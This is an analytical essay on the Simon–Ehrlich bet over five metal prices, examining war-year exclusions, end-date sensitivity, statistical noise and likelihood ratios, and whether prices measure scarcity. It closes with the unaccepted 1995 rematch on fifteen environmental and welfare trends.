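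The clause also covers only the settlement date, when a window ends. The arithmetic implies that Pooley and Tupy dropped the windows that ended in a war year and kept those that began in one. This follows the contract, but it tilts the count toward Simon. Prices tend to be high during wars, so the dropped windows tend to favor Ehrlich and the kept ones tend to favor Simon. For example, the basket's time price exceeded its 1900 level in only five years, and two of them fell in the First World War. A fair treatment of wars as a disturbance would remove both kinds of window.

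The number of excluded years also depends on what counts as a war. The United States last declared war in December 1941, so a strict reading of the clause would remove only the few windows that ended during the two world wars. Korea and Vietnam are easy to count as wars in the ordinary sense, but the War on Terror is harder because it has no clear end. If it runs from 2001 to the end of the series, it accounts for 19 of the 37 excluded years.

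Those 19 years include the large rise in metal prices of the 2000s. Kirchner, who is on Simon's side, attributes that rise to the speed at which China built factories and cities. Military operations in Afghanistan and Iraq can explain very little of it. The bet was about this sort of pressure, in which a large population becomes richer and wants more metal, and Simon's theory has to hold under it. Excluding those years removes Ehrlich's best window, 1998 to 2008, for a reason unrelated to why he would have won it.

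The move to time prices is justified under one reasonable idea of scarcity, but the war exclusion, at least in this form, mainly removes evidence for Ehrlich.

### Where the series stops

Commodity prices have swung so much since 2000 that the end date of a long comparison often determines its result. McClintick and Emmett stopped at 2000, when prices were close to a low, and found the five metals at half their 1900 price. Kiel and colleagues stopped at 2008, near the top of the boom, and criticised earlier writers for missing the boom.

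The investor Jeremy Grantham (2011), in *Resource Limitations 2*, a letter to clients of his firm GMO, concedes that Simon won "fair and square" but calls ten years an unsatisfactory period for anyone interested in the ideas. He proposes measuring from 1980 to the date of his letter, which he admits is equally arbitrary. Over that period, he writes, Ehrlich would have won on four of the five metals, all except tin, and by a large margin on the most important commodities taken together.

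Grantham gives no prices for the five metals and does not say how he corrected for inflation. One of his four is doubtful, because Kirchner finds chromium, copper and nickel above their 1980 level in 2010, a year before the letter, but not tin or tungsten. In 2005 tungsten sold for slightly less in cash than in 1980, and for 57 per cent less after inflation. Its real price would have had to more than double by 2011 to put Ehrlich ahead on that metal. Without tungsten, Ehrlich would still have led by three metals to two.

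The timing of the letter is a bigger problem. Three months before it, Grantham argued in *Time to Wake Up* (2011) that the age of cheap resources was over for good. He calculated that if the old declining price trends still held, the chance of copper being as expensive as it was then was about 1 in 17,000, and for nickel 1 in 290. He concluded that the trends had changed and that prices would keep rising. According to Kirchner, real commodity prices instead mostly drifted down for the rest of the decade. In 2020, the year of the pandemic, prices of the original metals, excluding tungsten, were again below their 1980 level.

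Grantham made roughly the mistake he thought Simon's admirers had made. They treat a price fall that began near a peak as permanent, and he did much the same with a rise that ended near one. He was right that a price so far from its trend is very unlikely if prices are normally distributed around the trend, as he assumed. But commodity prices go through long booms and slumps, which make such distances much more common than that assumption implies.

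Kirchner's longest comparison also depends on the end date. He imagines a bet made in 1900 and asks who is ahead at each later date. Simon clearly leads for the first 99 years. By 2024, however, he narrowly loses on the count, because only copper and nickel are cheaper in real terms than they were in 1900. Kirchner blames China's rise and the war in Ukraine for most of the change. Measured in hours of work, the price of the same metals fell 87 per cent over nearly the same period, and Simon wins comfortably whichever recent year one picks. Even by this measure, though, some of the gain has recently been lost. Human Progress' *Update on the Five Metals from the Simon–Ehrlich Bet* finds that the metals became 546 per cent more abundant between 1900 and 2022, compared with 684 per cent in the article that stopped at 2019. The two figures may average the metals differently, so the size of the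 drop is uncertain, but the most likely reason for it is a rise in metal prices after the pandemic.

### Who is ahead now?

In September 2025, the bet's 45th anniversary, Kirchner updated the comparison with 2024 prices. He found that copper and chromium were above their 1980 prices in real terms and that nickel, tin and tungsten were below, which put Simon ahead on three of the five metals. For tungsten, however, he had to use a USGS series that ends in 2019, and Jacks's index uses a different deflator from the one in the bet.

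The bet depended on the combined change in the five metals' inflation-adjusted prices, so large rises in two metals could outweigh falls in the other three. US consumer prices in 2025 averaged about 3.91 times their 1980 level, so Ehrlich would be ahead on any metal whose 2025 price was more than about 3.91 times its 1980 price.

| Metal | Average price in 1980 | Break-even price in 2025 | Real price in 2024 against 1980, from Kirchner |
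|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | $1.01/lb | $3.95/lb | Higher |
| Chromium | $3.48/lb | $13.60/lb | Higher |
| Nickel | $2.96/lb | $11.56/lb | Lower |
| Tin | $8.46/lb | $33.05/lb | Lower |
| Tungsten | $130/unit | $508/unit | Lower (2019) |

The original payoff formula gives the result of the whole bet at any recent date, in 1980 dollars, if each metal's current price replaces its 1990 real price and its break-even price replaces its 1980 real price. The break-even prices rise each year with the CPI, so a 2026 settlement needs slightly higher ones.

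The table's break-even price for chromium is for the pure metal, and Jacks's chromium series may not track it. Pure chromium sold for about $2.63 a pound in 2005, or roughly $4.50 in 2025 money, so its real price would have had to triple since then to pass its 1980 level. If it did not, copper was the only one of the five metals above its 1980 real price in 2024. Simon was probably ahead on the 1980 basket that year, and fairly clearly so if the pure metal is the right measure.

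A bet covering only the latest ten years would not start from the high prices of 1980. A bet from 2010 to 2020 would have favored Simon, because it began during the Chinese boom and ended in the pandemic. A bet starting in the mid-2010s would have begun after several years of falling prices and then covered the disruption of the pandemic and the war in Ukraine, though chromium, which had jumped most sharply in 2022, fell back over the next two years. Ehrlich's chances are better over that period than over the 45 years since 1980. Tungsten could decide the result, because Chinese policy strongly influences its price, as it did in the 1980s.

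## What can one ten-year price bet show about scarcity?

The result of a ten-year price bet is sensitive to its start and end dates because trends and random swings grow at different rates. A steady trend grows in proportion to time, so a price that rises 3 per cent a year rises about ten times as much in ten years as in one. Random swings partly cancel out, since a strike one year may be followed by a glut the next. Their combined size grows only with the square root of time, so over a short period they usually hide the trend.

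### Trend and noise

How short is short? Take an illustrative basket whose real price moves at random by about 17 per cent in a typical year. That figure is its volatility, the standard deviation of its yearly changes. If each year's movement is independent of the last, ten years of them have a standard deviation of 17 × √10, or about 54 per cent. (These percentages are logarithmic, which makes a doubling and a halving equal and opposite.)

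Now suppose Ehrlich was right and the basket also drifts upwards by 3 per cent a year. After a decade the trend has added 30 per cent, a little over half the size of a typical swing. The chance that the basket nevertheless ends the decade cheaper is

Chance of a lower price = Φ(−trend × √years ÷ volatility)

where Φ is the share of a bell curve lying below the given number of standard deviations. Here the number is −0.56 and the chance is about 29 per cent. Ehrlich could have been right about the direction of prices and still lost nearly three bets in ten.

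Simon's position was no safer. If the basket's price tends to fall by 1 per cent a year, it ends the decade lower about 57 per cent of the time, so he loses about 43 bets in 100 despite being right about the trend. The 1 per cent is roughly the rate at which *The Economist*'s index of industrial commodity prices fell in real terms between 1862 and 1999, according to Cashin and McDermott's *The Long-Run Behavior of Commodity Prices* (2002). Ehrlich never named a rate, so the 3 per cent is a guess at what he expected. It would have made the basket about 35 per cent more expensive by 1990.

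The 17 per cent volatility is also an assumption, and measured figures for the five metals together are hard to find. The nearest is a World Bank figure of 11.5, reported by the economics website MacroScan, for a broad index of non-energy commodities from 1970 to 1998. It measures the spread in the size of yearly changes, ignoring whether they were rises or falls. If the changes follow a bell curve centred near zero, this implies an ordinary volatility of about 19 per cent. The five metals should be more volatile than a broad index, but 17 per cent is at least in the right region.

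Estimating the trend itself takes far longer than ten years. The standard error of an estimated yearly trend is the volatility divided by the square root of the number of years. With volatility of 17 per cent, a 2 per cent trend needs (2 × 17 ÷ 2)² = 289 years of prices to be two standard errors from zero, the usual minimum for calling it real. USGS prices for the five metals start in 1900, so the record is too short.

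This calculation assumes that every shock to the price is permanent. If prices eventually return to their trend, the swings stop growing and a century of data becomes much more useful. This helps a ten-year bet much less, because shocks to metal prices take so long to fade. In *How Persistent Are Shocks to World Commodity Prices?*, Cashin, Liang and McDermott (2000) found in monthly prices from 1957 to 1998 that shocks typically last a long time, though the length varies widely between commodities.

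*150 Years of Boom and Bust* (Stuermer 2014) estimates what drove the prices of copper, lead, tin and zinc between 1840 and 2010. It uses a statistical model of yearly world output, world production of each metal and its real price to separate three kinds of surprise: faster or slower world growth than expected, disruptions to a metal's supply from strikes, cartels or disasters, and a remainder that Stuermer attributes mainly to changes in stockpiles. To tell these apart, he assumes that trouble in one metal's market cannot permanently change world output, and that stockpiling cannot permanently change how much metal the world produces.

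Unexpected changes in world growth caused most of the large booms and slumps. Their effect on the price lasted about five years for zinc, seven for lead, ten for tin and fifteen for copper. The recession of 1981 could therefore still have been holding down the price of copper when Ehrlich wrote his cheque, and Stuermer names that recession among the main reasons prices fell in the decades after 1975. He is less consistent about supply disruptions. He writes in his summary that their effects last five years at most, but he also describes effects of more than ten years on copper and more than fifteen on tin.

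### How much should the 1990 result have moved anyone?

A likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a result is under one view than under its rival. In the example, the basket's price has a 57 per cent chance of falling if the trend is −1 per cent and a 29 per cent chance if it is +3 per cent, so the ratio is about 2. Someone who thought the two views equally likely in 1980 should have ended 1990 giving Simon's view a probability of about two in three.

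An Ehrlich victory would have been slightly weaker evidence than Simon's victory was. A price rise had a probability of 71 per cent on Ehrlich's view and 43 per cent on Simon's, a ratio of about 1.7.

Simon won by a lot, but this is surprisingly little more evidence for his view than a narrow win would have been. The ratio is 2.1 using the exact size of the fall, at the more likely figure of 36 per cent, and 2.6 using the 45 per cent fall in yearly average prices. A large fall counts against Ehrlich's view, but it would also surprise someone who expected prices to slip by about 10 per cent in a decade, so either view has to explain the fall mostly by metal prices being volatile that decade.

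The likelihood ratio depends much more on how one interprets Ehrlich's prediction. Between 1955 and 1980 the basket's real price rose by about 55 per cent, or 1.8 per cent a year. If he was only projecting that trend forward, the ratio is 1.5, and the result is weak evidence. If he expected depletion to double the price of metals in ten years, a fall had only about a 10 per cent chance of happening on his view. The ratio is then about 6, which would move someone who gave the two views equal odds to 86 per cent confidence in Simon's. The bet was therefore fairly good evidence against a prediction of imminent shortages, but poor evidence against the neo-Malthusian view that resources would slowly become scarcer over a century.

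The causes of the price falls should reduce the ratio further. Most of Ehrlich's loss came from tin and tungsten, which fell because a tin cartel went bankrupt and a government decided to export more tungsten. Such events are about equally likely whether or not the world is short of ore.

A longer bet would have been more informative:

| Length of bet | Total trend at +3% a year | Typical random swing | Chance of a lower price if trend is +3% | Chance of a lower price if trend is −1% | Likelihood ratio if Simon wins |
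|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3% | 17% | 43% | 52% | 1.2 |
| 10 years | 30% | 54% | 29% | 57% | 2.0 |
| 25 years | 75% | 85% | 19% | 62% | 3.3 |
| 50 years | 150% | 120% | 11% | 66% | 6.2 |
| 100 years | 300% | 170% | 4% | 72% | 19 |

The price trend becomes larger than a typical swing only after about 32 years. Simon's published offer would have allowed a bet of little more than one year, which on these numbers would have been nearly worthless as evidence. A fifty-year bet would have been useful evidence, but both men were 48, and as the economist David Henderson notes on Econlib, one party to a long-run bet may not live to pay or collect.

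### Ninety-nine windows and ten decades

Rerunning the bet from every possible starting year doesn't solve this problem as well as it seems to, because the ten-year windows overlap. Kiel and colleagues found that Ehrlich won 61 of 99 windows. That would be impressive if the windows were separate experiments, since a fair coin gives 61 or more heads in 99 tosses only slightly more than 1 per cent of the time.

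But the ten-year windows overlap. Those starting in 1950 and 1951 share nine of their ten yearly price changes, so they usually have the same winner. If real prices moved at random with no trend, neighbouring windows would have the same winner about 86 per cent of the time. Prices from 1900 to 2008 contain 108 yearly changes, enough for only ten separate decades. Winning about six decades out of ten could easily happen by chance, since a fair coin comes up heads at least six times in ten tosses 38 per cent of the time.

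Counting every ten-year window gives a little more information than counting ten separate decades. For a price without a trend, 99 overlapping windows are worth about 14 independent ones. That gives the win rate a standard error of about 13 percentage points, so Ehrlich's 61.6 per cent is less than one standard error above 50. An underlying win rate anywhere from about 35 to 88 per cent would fit the data. A basket bought with equal sums also favours the buyer even when metals have no trend, so the win rate expected by chance should be somewhat above 50 per cent, which makes Ehrlich's result even less surprising.

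The 25-year windows overlap even more, since 84 of them fit into 108 years but only four can be separate. Counts that favour Simon have the same weakness, including the one in which he wins 54 per cent of windows on time prices.

Because the ten-year windows overlap, one event can also decide many bets. If prices collapse and stay low for five years, five windows in a row start from a low base, and Ehrlich's side has a good chance of winning all of them. According to the Breakthrough Institute, Sabin attributes Ehrlich's high win rate largely to the collapse in commodity prices after the First World War.

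Oil is an extreme example of how much the starting year matters. Resilience's *Lucky economists, unlucky scientists?* describes two hypothetical bets. In the first, someone bets in 1864, with oil at $110 a barrel in 2009 dollars, that the price will fall, and wins whether the bet ends after one year or a hundred. In the second, someone bets in 1892, at $13, that the price will rise, and wins in every later year except 1931, 1933, 1945 and 1963 to 1973. The article concludes that neither bet would have indicated anything about the scarcity of oil. That is a little too strong, because a century-long fall from $110 means that oil became easier to get than in 1864. But both bettors could have won in many of the same years and drawn opposite lessons.

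Kiel and colleagues conclude from their count that it is wrong to use the bet as an argument against environmental regulation. That conclusion requires only that one decade be weak evidence, which it is. They also present the record as favouring Ehrlich, but ten or fourteen decades of data cannot support that.

### Does a price measure scarcity?

More data would help only if a metal's price tracks its scarcity. The best argument that it does is that the people who own and trade the metal act on what they expect. If miners and traders came to believe that copper would be much scarcer in 2000 than in 1990, miners would expect to earn more by leaving some ore in the ground to sell later, and traders by buying copper and storing it. Both decisions take copper off the market, so the price rises years before the shortage arrives. Anyone with private knowledge of a coming shortage can also profit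 by buying, which moves the price. The price therefore combines what many people with money at stake expect about future deposits, mining methods and demand, and a biologist estimating reserves has no comparable way to collect that information.

If 1980 metal prices already included everyone's expectations, they included whatever scarcity people could foresee, so changes over the next ten years mostly reflected surprises. If everyone had known in 1980 that tin was running out, tin would already have been expensive, and its price might well have fallen afterwards. Strictly, Simon and Ehrlich were betting on whether metal traders in 1980 were too worried about scarcity or not worried enough, and the traders turned out to be too worried.

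The economist Harold Hotelling's 1931 model of exhaustible resources explains how a price can fall while a finite stock runs down. A mine owner can dig up a pound of copper today and put the profit in the bank, or leave it in the ground. Leaving it makes sense only if the profit on a pound will grow at least as fast as the bank's interest. So in the model the profit per pound, which economists call the scarcity rent, rises at the rate of interest. The market price is that rent plus the cost of extraction. For an abundant metal, extraction is most of the price, so a large enough fall in its cost can lower the price even as the rent rises.

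In an invented case, copper sells for $1.00 a pound, of which 95 cents is cost and 5 cents is rent. The rent grows at the interest rate, 5 per cent a year, while better methods cut the cost by 1 per cent a year. After ten years the rent is 8 cents and the cost is 86, so the price is 94 cents. The price falls until year 23, returns to a dollar around year 41, and is close to $2.90 by year 80. The stock is finite throughout and everyone knows it, yet someone who bet at the start that the price would rise over ten years would have lost.

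Meadows reports the objection that prices barely respond to physical depletion until the stock is nearly gone. Until then, on this argument, governments, cartels, speculators and shifts in bargaining power between owners, workers and buyers move prices. She quotes Ehrlich making the same complaint after he lost, when he compared Simon to a man who jumps off the Empire State Building and says, as he passes the tenth floor, that things are going well so far.

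If the objection is right, though, Ehrlich was also wrong to take the bet. A theory on which prices stay low until the last moment does not predict a rise by 1990, and it gives the same forecast as Simon's theory for most of the life of the resource. A price fall is therefore about equally likely under both theories.

Meadows lists what Ehrlich could have bet on instead, according to the people who make this argument:

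- the grade of the ore that miners dig
- the capital it takes to produce a ton of pure metal
- the effort of finding the next deposit
- the environmental damage from mining and refining

She adds that figures for these were not readily available. The first three are less independent of price than they look, because buyers of copper have to pay for capital, exploration and the extra digging that poorer ore requires. If ore grades fall while the price holds steady, miners have found cheaper ways to process poor ore, and Simon would count that as a victory. Whether it is one depends on what scarcity means. To Simon, a thing is scarce if people must give up a lot to get it, while a geologist may mean that little of it is left.

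Metal prices, however, often leave out environmental damage because mining companies don't pay for it, so a metal can become cheaper to buy while its total cost to everyone rises. This is the strongest part of the objection, and it also applies to goods that have no market price.

Lawn (2010), in *On the Ehrlich-Simon bet*, argues that both men misunderstood what they were betting on. He says resource prices reflect how scarce one type of resource is relative to others, not absolute scarcity. He thinks Simon won by luck, because other factors affected prices in the 1980s more than rising absolute scarcity did.

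The bet adjusted prices for inflation using the CPI, so its result might not reveal a general shortage. If metals, oil and farmland all ran short at once, the prices of food, fuel and copper could double together. The CPI would roughly double too, leaving copper's real price about the same. Ehrlich would then have won nothing on copper, even though he was right about scarcity.

That criticism of the CPI is fair, but we can check for the situation that worries Lawn by measuring prices in hours of work. If everything became scarce together, an hour of work would buy less and less. Instead, the hours of American blue-collar work needed to buy the basket fell by about 87 per cent between 1900 and 2019. General scarcity on the scale of Lawn's example would have shown up in that figure. The check is incomplete, because wages can rise for a long time while people run down a stock that will matter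 later. Lawn's distinction between absolute and relative scarcity is partly about that problem.

### The long record

Economists began testing for rising scarcity well before the bet. In *Scarcity and Growth* (1963), Harold Barnett and Chandler Morse concluded that natural resources had not become scarcer in the United States between 1870 and 1957, a period in which, as Kirchner notes, the country went from farming to industry. Their main measure, the labour and capital needed to produce a unit of raw material, fell for minerals. This measure is close to one of the physical measures on Meadows's list, so people who distrust prices already had a long test of scarcity based on production costs, at least for one country up to the 1950s.

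Stuermer's price series starts thirty years earlier and covers the world market. He finds a downward trend for copper that is clearly distinguishable from zero, weaker signs of decline for lead and zinc, and no trend for tin. His trend estimates are small (−0.002 for copper), but they are not yearly rates of decline, because the model also includes past prices, which carry each year's effect into later years. If four-fifths of any deviation lasted into the following year, copper's long-run decline would be about 1 per cent a year. In the journal version, *150 Years of Boom and Bust* (2016), he extends the data to 2014 and reports that prices return to "declining or stable" trends after each boom.

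Our World in Data cites Stuermer's study for the claim that prices of many more minerals than the five metals in the wager have been "basically trend-less" since 1840. The study covers only four metals. Two of them, copper and tin, were in the wager, and Stuermer says copper is an exception to that description. His result supports Simon slightly better than the quotation suggests, but for fewer metals than Our World in Data claims.

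Conversable Economist (2023), an economics blog, similarly reports that real metal prices have cycled around "a quite flat trend" over the past century. It attributes this partly to better fabrication and new alloys, which let manufacturers use less metal without losing strength. Farm prices have trended downwards over the same period, largely because of rising productivity. Food was closer than metals to what Ehrlich had warned about, and Hannah Ritchie of Our World in Data finds it odd that he agreed to bet on metals.

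The broadest index is less favourable to Simon. David Jacks's *From boom to bust* (2024) covers 42 commodities, whose output was worth $7.43 trillion in 2019. Weighting them by the value of their production in 1975, Jacks finds that real prices rose by 41 per cent between 1900 and 2023, or 0.28 per cent a year. Since 1950 they have risen by 0.53 per cent a year. He also identifies three complete cycles, each a period of several years above the long-run trend. The latest began in 1996 and peaked in 2010.

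A 41 per cent rise over 123 years doesn't fit Simon's claim that shortages end by leaving prices lower than before. It fits a strong version of Ehrlich's view much worse, since prices rising at 3 per cent a year since 1900 would now be nearly 40 times their original level. Under the method used above for the bet, with volatility at 11.5 per cent, Jacks's figure is about 30 times as probable if the true trend is flat as if it is a rise of 3 per cent a year. At 19 per cent volatility, this likelihood ratio drops to between 3 and 4, which is still stronger evidence than the bet provided. The same data barely distinguish a flat trend from a decline of 1 per cent a year.

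Start and end dates matter even here. Jacks finds a rise of 16 per cent between 1975 and 2023, while Kirchner, using the same dataset, finds that the 42-commodity index was lower in 2024 than in 1980. Kirchner may have weighted the commodities differently, but starting five years later is probably enough to turn the rise into a fall. He also observes that most studies found a downward trend until the late 1990s, when prices were near a major low, and that results have been more mixed since. Cashin and McDermott's series stops in 1999, so that low probably explains part of their 1 per cent decline.

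Ritchie's argument for Simon uses the quantity produced as well as the price. A flat price alone could mean that nobody wanted much more of the metal. But copper output has risen 40-fold since 1900, so a flat price means that supply grew about as fast as demand for over a century, through two world wars and the industrialisation of Japan and China. If a finite stock had been limiting supply in that period, buyers competing for 40 times as much metal should have raised the price a lot. This is much better evidence than the bet, because it covers twelve decades and tests the mechanism Simon and Ehrlich were arguing about.

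The pessimist's best reply starts from the same forty-fold growth, which over about 120 years is roughly 3 per cent a year. If that growth continued, the next 23 years or so would require as much new copper as has been mined in all of history. A century of flat prices shows how well supply coped with much smaller quantities. Ritchie is suitably cautious, concluding only that the world is not close to running out of these metals "any time soon".

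## Why was there no second bet, and who would have won it?

Simon and Ehrlich each proposed a second bet in the 1990s, and neither would accept the other's terms. Ehrlich proposed 15 trends, most of them environmental, and would have won on eleven by 2004. Simon proposed measures like life expectancy and food supply, and would have won on nearly all of them. People still argue about which man's list was the fairer test.

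### From metals to "any trend"

After Ehrlich paid up, Simon offered to bet again for $20,000, on whatever resources and dates Ehrlich preferred. Ehrlich did not accept. Meadows quotes him saying that metal prices would still rise "eventually", but that this was a minor point. That prediction had no date, so it could not be used for a second bet. Ehrlich said the resource that worried him most was the planet's shrinking capacity to absorb what people do to it. He would have lost again if he had bet on the same five metals from 1990 to 2000.

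"A single bet proves little, of course," Simon wrote of his victory in an essay quoted on the website of the science writer Matt Ridley. He therefore broadened the offer, staking a week's or a month's pay that just about any trend in material human welfare would improve. His opponent could choose the trend, such as life expectancy, the price of a natural resource or some measure of air quality. In *Resources and Population*, written for physicists in 1996, he again let the opponent choose "the trend, the country, and the future year" and promised any winnings to research.

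Simon and Ehrlich came closest to a second bet in May 1995. On 12 May Simon published an essay in the *San Francisco Chronicle* challenging environmentalists to bet on "any trend pertaining to material human welfare". According to The Scientist's *Notebook*, Ehrlich and Stephen Schneider, a climatologist also at Stanford, replied in the same newspaper three days later. They offered to bet $1,000 on each of 15 trends, all of which they expected to get worse over ten years. The *Chronicle* published Simon's refusal on 18 May.

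### The fifteen trends

*The Simon-Ehrlich Rematch*, a post by the economist Bryan Caplan on Bet On It, reproduces the whole list with the reasons Ehrlich and Schneider gave. The table groups the trends by kind. Each trend compares 2004 with 1994, except the temperature and grain trends, which use three-year averages.

| Kind of trend | What Ehrlich and Schneider bet on | Why they said it mattered |
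|---|---|---|
| Atmosphere (5) | Higher average temperature in 2002–04 than in 1992–94; more carbon dioxide; more nitrous oxide; more ozone in the lower atmosphere; significantly more sulphur dioxide from Asia | Drought and floods, smog, acid rain, damage to health and crops |
| Land and food per person (5) | Less fertile cropland; less agricultural soil; less rice and wheat; less firewood in developing countries; a smaller ocean fish catch | Erosion, building on farmland, overfishing, dependence on wood for fuel |
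| Forests and species (2) | Significantly less virgin tropical moist forest; fewer plant and animal species | Sources of medicines; working parts of the systems that support human life |
| Health (2) | More deaths from AIDS; lower sperm counts and more reproductive disorders | The spread of AIDS in Africa and Asia; chemicals that disrupt hormones |
| Inequality (1) | A wider wealth gap between the richest and poorest tenths of humanity | No reason given |

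In *Betrayal of Science and Reason*, the Ehrlichs explained that nearly every long-run trend fluctuates in the short run, and that Ehrlich and Schneider chose 15 trends so that a fluke would not decide the result. Ehrlich had some reason to worry about flukes after the first bet. But 15 trends give much less protection if they depend on one another, and several of these did. The world's population grew by about 14 per cent between 1994 and 2004, so anything that stayed constant in total fell by about 12 per cent per person. Ehrlich and Schneider acknowledged that population growth would reduce cropland per person even if nobody paved over any fields.

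The starting point of the temperature bet also favored Ehrlich and Schneider. Mount Pinatubo, a volcano in the Philippines, erupted in 1991 and cooled the planet for a couple of years, so the 1992–94 average was unusually low, as a climatologist would have known. The two would probably have won from a normal baseline too, but the eruption made the bet safer for them.

Some of the terms would have been hard to settle. Nobody has a count of the world's species, "significantly" has no fixed meaning, and the sperm-count bet combined two claims without specifying what should happen if only one came true. The 1980 bet used published metal prices, which left much less room for argument.

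### Why Simon refused

Simon complained that Ehrlich and Schneider wanted to bet on the wrong kind of thing. He compared their offer to a bet about the Olympics in which he predicted that average performances would be better at the next Games than at the last, and his opponents wanted to bet on "the conditions of the track, or the weather, or the officials" instead of the athletes' results.

The comparison fits part of the list well. People burn less firewood as they become richer and switch to gas or electricity, so a fall in firewood per person can be good news. As yields rise, farmers need less land to feed each person, and people who can afford meat and vegetables may eat less rice and wheat. In the same post, Caplan asks why Ehrlich and Schneider chose cropland instead of food production, rice and wheat instead of calories, and the gap between rich and poor instead of the income of the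 poorest tenth. Ehrlich could have won on each of the chosen measures while everyone became better off.

But Simon's track analogy doesn't fit the whole list. AIDS deaths directly measure human welfare, and reproductive disorders are illnesses. The measures Simon later said he would accept began with mortality and morbidity (how many people die and how many are ill), so by his own standard he had no reason to object to the AIDS bet. Sulphur dioxide is a borderline case, because it harms lungs directly and Simon had offered to bet on a measure of air quality.

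There was also a gap between what Simon had claimed in the *Chronicle* and what he had offered to bet on. He wrote there that "every measure of material and environmental welfare" had improved, and that all long-run trends ran against the doomsayers. His challenge was narrower and covered only material human welfare. Ehrlich and Schneider answered the claim, while Simon stood by the wording of the challenge. Schneider made this complaint in APS News, the newspaper of the American Physical Society, where he quoted Simon's refusal to bet on "particular physical conditions such as the ozone layer". As Schneider saw it, a thinning ozone layer was plainly a loss of environmental welfare. (Neither man seems to have mentioned that the ozone layer was not on the list. The ozone in the bet was the pollutant near the ground.)

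Simon's wording later changed, and in his 1996 article he wrote that "almost every" measure of "material and environmental human welfare" was improving. In a passage that Caplan quotes on Econlib (2008), the Ehrlichs listed three results they had hoped for from their offer: Simon might withdraw his claim that all trends were positive, he might pay $10,000 to $15,000 to environmental charities, or the public might see that he would not back his rhetoric. They wrote that they got only the last. If Simon added "almost" in response to them, they also partly achieved the first.

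*Care to Wager Again?*, the 2021 study by Desrochers, Geloso and Szurmak, finds two reasons for Simon's refusal besides his preference for direct measures. One was government policy. Simon's theory was about what people do in free markets, so he had limited the 1980 offer to raw materials not under government control. Governments set the rules for forests, fisheries and air, and he often argued that they damaged the environment by interfering with markets or failing to secure property rights. A worsening trend might therefore reflect bad policy rather than a natural limit.

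The other was a version of the environmental Kuznets curve, named after Simon Kuznets, whose work had helped to change Julian Simon's mind about population. Pollution rises when a poor country industrialises and falls once its people are rich enough to pay for cleaner air. On this view, sulphur dioxide from Asia could rise for years and still fall in the long run.

Both reasons are consistent with Simon's earlier writing, but they narrow his claim. If trends can worsen wherever governments make bad policy, or wherever a country is still getting rich, then "all long-run trends" applies to far fewer places, and over a far longer period, than readers of the *Chronicle* would have assumed.

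### What happened by 2004, and afterwards

Desrochers, Geloso and Szurmak looked for data matching the wording of each of the 15 trends. Where none existed, they used the nearest available series as a proxy and marked the measurement as problematic. For example, they awarded the bet on "fertile cropland" to Ehrlich and Schneider even though specialists do not record that quantity. They reasoned that population had grown too much for drained wetlands and ploughed-up pasture to keep pace.

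Bet On It's *Truth Serum* quotes their tallies:

| Period | Ehrlich and Schneider win | Simon wins | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994–2004, the bet as offered | 11 | 1 | 3 |
| 1994 to the latest data | 9 | 3 | 3 |

If the uncertain bets were void, Simon's side would have owed $10,000 in 2005, at $1,000 a trend. Simon had died seven years earlier. Desrochers admires Simon, and *Care to Wager Again?* ends by favouring him, so bias is unlikely to explain its finding that he would have lost on the bet's own terms.

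Simon does somewhat better over the longer period, most clearly on AIDS. Ehrlich and Schneider correctly predicted a large rise in deaths, but deaths peaked in the mid-2000s, about when the bet would have ended, and then fell steeply as antiretroviral drugs reached more patients. Two more trends are moving in Simon's direction but have not reached the point where he would win. Even if he won both, Ehrlich and Schneider would still lead by seven to five.

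Desrochers and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the balance shifts towards Simon. They get there by discounting indicators that they consider badly measured or irrelevant to welfare, and by adding a separate count of the measures Simon preferred. These results do favour him strongly:

- A child born in 1994 could expect to live 66.1 years. The figure was 68.7 for a child born in 2004 and 72.6 for one born in 2018.
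- The food supply, in calories per person, increased over the ten years of the proposed bet.
- Fish consumption per person, including farmed fish, rose by 7 per cent from 1994 to 2004 and by another 17 per cent to 2015.
- Skin cancer rates, adjusted for age, have increased mildly since 1995, which is the one result against him.

Simon had suggested using skin cancer deaths to test whether damage to the ozone layer was hurting people. Better detection can raise the number of recorded cases without raising deaths, so deaths could have followed a different trend from cases.

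Who would have won on fish depends on the measure. Ehrlich and Schneider proposed betting on the ocean catch per person, which leaves out fish farms. Nobody owns the fish in the open sea, so Caplan thinks anyone should expect boats to deplete them as demand grows and farms to replace the loss. Ehrlich wins if the measure is ocean catch per person, and Simon wins if it is the total amount of fish eaten per person.

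### Does an offer nobody accepted prove anything?

Caplan, who bets often, argues that a bet is persuasive because both sides agree beforehand on what to measure, so the loser cannot sensibly claim later that he really won. Anyone can write terms so lopsided that no sensible opponent would accept them, so a refusal is weak evidence. One reader of his post objected to the words "won" and "lost", asking whether Caplan would lose anything by refusing to bet that the sun will rise tomorrow.

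Simon's refusal was reasonable, at least for the more predictable trends, because a win on them would have been weak evidence for Ehrlich's view. Carbon dioxide had risen for as long as anyone had measured it, and Simon, who habitually projected the longest available trend, would have expected it to keep rising. Suppose Ehrlich gave a rise a 99 per cent chance and Simon gave it 95 per cent. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.04, so a rise would hardly change a neutral observer's view. Eleven independent wins of this kind would give a combined ratio of about 1.6, less than the rough figure of 2 for the metals bet.

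Caplan's argument works equally well against Simon's list. Ehrlich and Schneider refused his measures, just as he refused theirs, so by Caplan's standard the good results on life expectancy and calories carry no special weight either. Those results were also predictable. Life expectancy had been rising for decades, and Ehrlich's own analogy, a man still unhurt as he falls past the tenth floor, allows for good results before a crash. Ehrlich would have bet against further gains only if he expected the crash within ten years. He had made forecasts of that kind around 1970, but the 15 trends of 1995 include no famine or collapse.

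Caplan takes this as evidence that betting improves people's thinking. He calls the list 15 "mild-mannered claims" and says that even the prospect of a wager made Ehrlich temporarily reasonable. Ehrlich and Schneider may instead have chosen trends they were sure of, as people with $15,000 at stake would. They could have gone on believing in a collapse while declining to bet on its date.

The Ehrlichs wrote that Simon "blusters and asserts" but would not bet on his claims, and his open invitation to pick any trend did turn out to have limits. But they also refused when he offered to bet on direct measures of welfare, such as life expectancy, leisure time and purchasing power. One reason they gave was that governments make policy area by area, so it makes sense to concentrate on the trends that need fixing, whatever else is improving. This justifies worrying about forests while incomes rise,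 but it doesn't explain why they couldn't also bet on incomes.

Ehrlich's side apparently missed a way to win the bet Simon offered. Simon let his opponent choose both the country and the trend, and his first example of a trend was life expectancy. Ehrlich and Schneider had already listed AIDS and noted that it was spreading in Africa. In South Africa and several of its neighbours, the epidemic cut life expectancy by several years between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s. If they had named one of those countries and a date around 2004, Simon could not have objected that the measure of welfare was indirect, and he would have lost. He could still have replied, fairly, that he was right about the world as a whole and about the long run.

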